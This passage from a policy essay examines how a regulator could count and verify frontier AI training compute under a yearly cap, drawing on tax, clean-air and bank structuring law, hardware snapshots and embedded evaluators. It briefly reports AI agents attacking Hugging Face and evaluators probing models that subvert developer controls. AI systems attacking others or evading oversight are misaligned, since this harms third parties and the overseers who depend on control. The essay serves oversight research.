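For decades, American courts have applied the step-transaction doctrine in tax law, under which they can treat several formally separate steps as one transaction. They use three main tests. The binding-commitment test is met if the parties were already obliged to take the later steps when they took the first. The mutual-interdependence test is met if the first step would have been pointless without the others. The end-result test, the broadest, is met if the parties intended from the start to reach a particular result through the whole series.

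*Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968) shows why the choice of test matters when the steps fall in different years. Pacific Telephone set up a new company for its business in the north-western United States. In 1961 it offered its shareholders rights to buy about 57% of the new company's shares, and in 1963 it offered them the rest. The shareholders would have paid less tax if the two offers had counted as one distribution. The Supreme Court refused to treat them as one because Pacific Telephone had made no binding commitment in 1961 to the second offer. The Court accepted that a single transaction can extend beyond one tax year, but people have to be able to tell what the first step was when they pay tax on it. A compute regulator would likewise need to know how to classify a run when it closes its year 1 accounts.

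Regulators face the same problem with factories under the US Clean Air Act. A company that changes a large existing plant generally needs a special permit if the change would raise emissions by a significant amount, such as 40 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Two changes that each add 30 tons could avoid the permit if they counted as separate projects. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency said that regulators should combine changes that are "substantially related", which depends on whether one change relies technically or economically on the other. Changes don't meet this test just because they happen close together or serve the plant's general purpose. If the first change has been in operation for three years or more, regulators may presume that the second is a separate project. The agency suspended this interpretation soon after issuing it but reaffirmed it in 2018.

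American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and splitting a transaction is a federal crime if the purpose is to avoid the report. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a man with a large gambling debt had bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each from different banks. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the prosecution hadn't proved he knew that splitting the payments was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, so prosecutors now only have to prove that the person meant to avoid the report.

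Banks add up all the cash they know one person deposited on the same business day and report the total if it is over the limit, so they don't have to judge anyone's intent. The criminal ban on splitting deposits to avoid these reports covers cases that the daily total misses, but it can also catch people who have done nothing else wrong. After the IRS seized money from small businesses that earned it legally but often made small deposits, Congress restricted such seizures in 2019 to money from an illegal source or money split to hide another crime.

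### Trying the tests on training runs

Under these laws, four kinds of evidence can show that several acts are really one: a common plan, closeness in time, dependence and intent. The table applies them to some training efforts that are divided or appear to be.

| Case | Common plan | Close in time | One depends on the other | Intent to avoid the limit | Should the regulator treat it as one run? |
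|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example run, cut at New Year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely | Yes |
| Ten specialised models trained for merging | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes under a ceiling |
| A new model trained from random weights, planned before its predecessor was finished | Yes | Often | No | No | No |
| Two rival designs trained together, with the worse one discarded | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
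| A security repair eight months after release | No | No | Yes | No | No, though a ceiling would still count the ancestry |

A common plan is weak evidence that two training runs belong to one effort, because every large developer plans several models ahead. A developer may decide on the size and launch date of a successor, book the chips and tell investors while the current model is still training. Under the end-result test, a regulator could call the two models parts of one programme, and a start-date rule would then assign the successor to the year its predecessor began. This would give the developer an incentive to plan less or to put less of its planning in writing.

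Timing alone is no better. Large computers are expensive to leave idle, so the next run often begins as soon as the last one finishes, even if the two are unrelated. The Clean Air Act's three years would also be far too long here, since a developer might produce several generations of models in that time.

Dependence distinguishes the cases best, as long as it means that one run uses weights from the other. Only the successor's developer knows how much it learned from the earlier model, but a run either starts from saved weights or it doesn't. The mutual interdependence test from tax law would awkwardly treat the two halves of the example run as separate, because a model with half its planned training can still be useful without the second half. The binding-commitment test would also separate them, because nothing obliges a developer to continue its own run.

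Intent works well as a reserve power but badly as the main test, since it would be hard to tell whether a developer split a run because of the cap. A developer might also stop at New Year because its budget runs by calendar year, or because engineers are installing new chips over the holiday.

A drafter could borrow the two layers of the banking rules. The mechanical layer might treat two runs as one if the same group of companies controls both and the second starts from the first's weights within 90 days of the first ending. The reserve layer would ban dividing or joining runs in order to change the charge. If the developer in the example divided its run at New Year under a start-date rule, the first half would use 0.6 of its year 1 allowance. When the developer declared the second half, the regulator would apply the 90-day rule, charge that half to year 1 too, and approve only the remaining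 0.4×10^27 FLOP. To finish the run, the developer would have to wait until the beginning of April to resume.

Frequent updates require another limit, on how long a chain of linked runs can last. If a developer updates a model every month, each update falls within 90 days of the one before, and the chain might never end. Suppose monthly updates begin on 1 October of year 1, continue for twelve months and use 0.05×10^27 FLOP each. Without a limit on the chain, a start-date rule would assign all 0.6×10^27 FLOP to year 1. If the regulator closed each chain after six months, the rule would assign 0.3×10^27 to each year. Accrual, which doesn't require linking runs, would assign 0.15×10^27 to year 1 and 0.45×10^27 to year 2.

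Planned successors remain the most likely source of honest disputes, particularly when the new model uses part of the old one. A developer might train most of a successor from random weights but copy in an image component that took 1% of the old model's compute. Read literally, the 90-day rule would join the two runs. A minimum threshold would help. For example, the rule could ignore inherited weights if the compute used to train them was less than 5% of the compute planned for the new model. In other doubtful cases, the developer could ask for a ruling in advance, as American taxpayers can ask the tax service for a private letter ruling on a planned transaction. The ruling would protect the developer only if the developer had described its plans accurately and then kept to them.

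## What an inspector would need to see

When a developer asks the regulator for a ruling, somebody has to check the developer's claims. Every attribution rule needs the same kind of check, but each depends on a different fact, and outsiders can establish some of these facts much more easily than others.

| Rule | What the developer must prove | Traces outside its own records | What only its own records show |
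|---|---|---|---|
| Start-date | The day the large run began, and its expected size | Chip deliveries, a rise in power use | The first training step, the plan for the run |
| Completion-date | The day training ended, and the total | A fall in power use, if no other job follows | The last training step, the first internal use |
| Accrual | Compute used up to midnight on 31 December | Number of chips, hours, electricity | Utilisation, tokens processed |
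| Ceiling that counts inherited compute | Which weights the run started from, and the compute behind them | Almost none | Checkpoints and old training logs |
| Linking rule | That one run started from another's weights, and that one group controls both | Company ownership records | The starting weights |

At 700 watts each, the 190,000 H100s in the example run draw about 133 megawatts, before cooling. If the chips were idle before 1 October, the electricity bills could show when the run started to within a day or so. Large computers are rarely idle, though, and if the run follows another job, the load may barely change. Power use also stays the same if the developer declares the run as two runs, split at New Year. A checkpoint is a file, so nothing outside the developer's storage shows where a run's weights came from.

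If a rule assigns a run by its start or completion date, a one-day error at New Year can put the whole run in the wrong compliance period, so an inspector needs to be certain about a few days around the boundary. Under accrual the same error hardly matters, but the inspector needs a reasonably good meter all year.

### Checking a declared total

The easiest check compares the developer's hardware-based and architecture-based estimates of training compute. The Joint Research Centre's *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. That margin may be adequate for a threshold, but it is far too loose for a cap. A developer could declare 0.6×10^27 FLOP by one method and 5×10^27 by the other without being flagged. The two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so a regulator enforcing a cap could demand an explanation for any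 gap above twofold.

The regulator could make a third estimate from energy use. The example run's chips consume about 294 gigawatt-hours in year 1. At 700 watts and 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, that much electricity corresponds to 1.5×10^27 FLOP at peak speed, or 0.6×10^27 at 40% utilisation. The inspector can therefore use the electricity bill to confirm the number of chips and the hours, but still has to get the utilisation from another source. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing estimates can't detect fraud, because the developer supplies the figures being compared.

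If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company's billing records can provide some figures that don't come from the developer. A customer that uses tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for several months is probably training a large model. More detailed data, such as the traffic between chips, can help tell training from other work.

The rental records give only an upper limit on training. For the example run, that limit is 1.5×10^27 FLOP in year 1, above the allowance of 1.0×10^27, so the records alone wouldn't prove compliance. Each cloud company also sees only the work done on its own machines, and its records are less independent when it is closely integrated with the developer or part of the same company. A European regulator would have the further difficulty that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Because of the legal obstacles, Erben and colleagues suggest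 considering a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for data to prove compliance.

Cloud companies could also be required to identify their large customers, as banks do, including each customer's corporate structure and ultimate owners. Under a cap, this would help most in applying the linking rule, which depends on whether the same group controls two runs.

A register of large clusters lists who has enough chips to train a frontier model. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s. The example run's computer, at 1.9×10^20 FLOP/s, would have been covered. A regulator could supplement the register with chip sellers' reports of large sales, or use satellite images and energy data to look for undeclared sites.

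An inspector can use a chip register to rule out a training run, but not to confirm one. A developer whose only computer had 50,000 H100s could perform about 0.31×10^27 FLOP in 182 days at 40% utilisation, which is too little to complete the example run. If a register lists 190,000 chips, the developer may have trained a model on them or used them for those six months to answer customers' queries.

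Regulators could also estimate training compute from a finished model's performance. Scaling laws link pretraining compute to test loss, and test loss helps predict benchmark scores, so a high score can suggest a large amount of compute. Erben and colleagues see this as a possible spot check on models declared to be well below a threshold. It needs no access to the company, but it is imprecise. If better algorithms make each FLOP 2.5 times as effective every year, as in the computer vision estimate used earlier, a regulator relying on last year's relationship would overestimate a new model's compute by a factor of 2.5. A benchmark score also doesn't show when the compute was used, so a model trained within one year could have the same score as one whose compute was split evenly across two.

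Employees may know things that meters don't record, such as why a run stopped on 31 December or whether managers regarded an "experiment" as the real run. Their evidence is most useful for enforcing the ban on dividing runs to change the charge, because that ban depends on intent. The AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and a cap could include similar protection, with a confidential channel for staff of developers and cloud companies. But a regulator can't rely on whistleblowers coming forward, and an engineer's recollection is a poor way to measure amounts of compute such as 0.1×10^27 FLOP.

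### Weights as evidence

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check training without relying on the developer's account. It uses the model's weights as a fingerprint of the training that produced them.

1. At random moments, software built into each chip briefly stops it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer keeps the copy, and the chip records a hash of it, either in its own protected memory or on a server the inspector trusts.
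2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the settings, the random seed, the training data in order and a series of checkpoints. It gives the inspector hashes of these first, so that it can't change them later.
3. The inspector picks chips at random from a register of who owns which chips, looks for signs of tampering and collects the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching weights and the transcript of the run they came from.
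5. On a small, isolated computer that both sides trust, the inspector re-runs a few short segments of training from one checkpoint to the next. The results should nearly match the saved weights. They won't match exactly, because hardware adds slight noise.

The inspector learns whether the checks succeeded but does not see the data or the model. Programs on the trusted computer can then examine the transcript for whatever the law limits, including total compute.

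An inspector needs to check few chips when the run is large. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. If a developer owns 100,000 H100s, he calculates that an inspector would need about 60 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27×10^26 FLOP within 30 days. For a run the size of GPT-3, which is about 400 times smaller, the inspector would need about 24,000. His guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the legal limit, because a snapshot taken before the run passes the limit doesn't prove an offence. In the example run, however, every chip takes part. If the limit were 1.0×10^27 FLOP, the run would be over it for its last 30 days, and any one chip would have a 95% chance of holding a snapshot from those days.

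One estimate for worldwide monitoring of training runs around 10^25 FLOP assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and arrives at roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. That would take about 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

A regulator could also use snapshots to work out how much compute belongs to each year, although Shavit designed them to catch forbidden runs. Sampling 100 chips would give about ten snapshots a day, or one every 2.4 hours. If their timestamps are reliable, matching them to the transcript would show how far training had progressed around midnight on 31 December, to within about 0.05% of the example run. The regulator could then multiply the tokens processed by that point by the operations per token, without a utilisation figure.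 This would make accrual easier to verify than it is now for work that the transcript covers.

An inspector could also use the same transcripts to verify a model's lineage. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that a known generator produces from a short seed, so that an inspector can confirm that nobody trained them beforehand. A cap that permits continued training could adapt this by requiring each run to start either from a checkable seed or from weights whose hash the developer filed at the end of an earlier run. The inspector could then apply the 90-day linking rule by comparing two hashes. Models trained before the system began would still require old records, so default figures would remain necessary for undocumented models.

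Start dates are harder to verify. Before training, a developer could have its chips log a hash of its settings and data, which would prove that the plan existed before the snapshots that follow. If the log has a trustworthy clock, it would also prove the date. But this doesn't obviously work for reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts become training data and so don't exist in advance. This gap matters more as reinforcement learning takes a growing share of compute.

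The storage and compute needed are uncertain. If the example model had 2 trillion weights stored at two bytes each, one checkpoint would take 4 terabytes, and saving one every hour for 182 days would fill about 17 petabytes, not counting the extra data needed to resume training. Re-running 1% of the training would occupy 1,900 H100s for six months and use 0.012×10^27 FLOP, which a cap would have to exempt. Shavit gives no measured overhead, but remarks that developers would accept 1% much more readily than 20%.

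The hardest part is showing that a transcript is genuine. Shavit's checks build on proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for proving that a developer trained a model. Other researchers later produced false transcripts that passed its original tests. Shavit needs a stronger method because he assumes that the developer has the true transcript and may be willing to spend more compute on a false one than on the training itself. He left a provably secure method as an open problem.

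Researchers have since demonstrated parts of such a system on small models. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh repeated training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip, which removes the noise in step 5. Their largest model was GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, while the example run has 2 trillion, about 17,000 times as many. The same year, Abbaszadeh and colleagues published Kaizen, which produces a cryptographic proof of training that anyone can check in a fraction of a second. Producing the proof took 15 minutes per training step for a network of 10 million parameters. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology for the whole scheme was not yet available, and that it would take a concerted effort by governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers.

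### When several jobs share the chips

In the example so far, the developer has used its 190,000 chips for one run. In practice, one computer may train a model, run experiments and serve customers on the same day, so enforcing a cap that counts only training requires separating these uses.

| Evidence | What it still shows on a shared cluster | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The total load | How much of the load was training |
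| Cloud company's records | Each customer's chips and hours | How one customer divided its chips among jobs, unless the records are very detailed |
| Register of clusters | The most anyone could have done | Any actual use |
| Architecture-based count | The tokens that each declared run processed | Runs that the developer left out |
| Benchmark scores | The finished model's ability | Which machine trained it, or when |
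| Weight snapshots | Which model was in a chip's memory at a random moment | How hard the chip was working |

Random snapshots come closest to showing how a developer's chip time was split between training and serving customers. If 600 of 1,000 snapshots match a training transcript and the rest match models serving customers, about 60% of the chip time went to training, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. A regulator could multiply that share by the total chip-hours, or use it to check the developer's own split.

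The estimate's accuracy depends on classifying each snapshot correctly. Chips of this kind also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network. Until there is one, some chips must remain outside the system, which can provide assurance only about the chips inside it. Inspectors also can't tell from a fragment of weights whether it came from an experiment or from the main run, so they would need transcripts for small runs too.

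If the law required separate chips for large training runs, which may be needed for accurate metering anyway, the electricity use, rental records and chip count would all be for one job. Developers would lose some flexibility because they couldn't briefly lend idle training chips to customers, but they already have reasons to keep a large run on one dedicated block of chips.

### Evaluators inside the companies

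Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a developer with access to its systems. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the access Anthropic would give as comparable to an employee's, including observing training and speaking with staff. An evaluator with that access could see when a run begins or ends, evidence that date-based rules lack.

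Anthropic has gone further so far. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings.

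Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The architecture-based method of calculating compute under a cap needs the number of active parameters. Without it, METR's team could presumably check chips and hours, but it couldn't calculate a total from the model's design.

An earlier METR project shows that outsiders can learn a lot about training but may be able to publish little of it. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data that included training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says this work was separate from the embedded-evaluator commitment, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic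 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR gave approximate completion times for three unreleased models, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists as July, August–September and September–October. Under a yearly cap, these dates would be precise enough to place all three models in 2026. Under a quarterly cap with a completion-date rule, the last range would not show which quarter the third model belongs in, because it spans the 30 September boundary.

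METR may well know the exact days. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. The four assessors it announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover safety and model behaviour.

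| Assessor | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, looking for signs that models subvert their developers' controls |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and a planned test of its monitoring |
| Transluce | A six-week review of its alignment evaluations after pretraining |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

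None of these assignments is to count compute, but some of the access would still be useful to an inspector. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that include access to model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs, and METR may sample checkpoints from the reinforcement-learning run. With a complete series of dated checkpoints, METR could probably work out how far that run had progressed by a given date. But OpenAI selected that run, and an inspector enforcing an allowance has to know about every run.

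Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo's team may speak to and can withhold information for reasons including security and intellectual property. In an NPR report reposted as HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

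These restrictions would hinder a compute inspector most in cases about intent. A log can show that training stopped on 31 December and resumed the next day, but messages between engineers are more likely to show why. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

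Inspectors would also have limited time. Three outside researchers investigated after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Mother Jones reports that they spent six days on site in total. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. A half-year run on 190,000 chips would also leave far more logs than a few people could read, so inspectors would have to sample them or rely on software they had already tested.

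The companies choose these evaluators and agree on terms with them, and Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, Accenture, directly. A law could instead let the regulator appoint the inspectors and give them whatever access the attribution rule requires. It could also avoid much of the dispute over redactions by having inspectors report daily compute totals and checkpoint hashes to the regulator in confidence, whereas METR writes for the public, including Anthropic's competitors.
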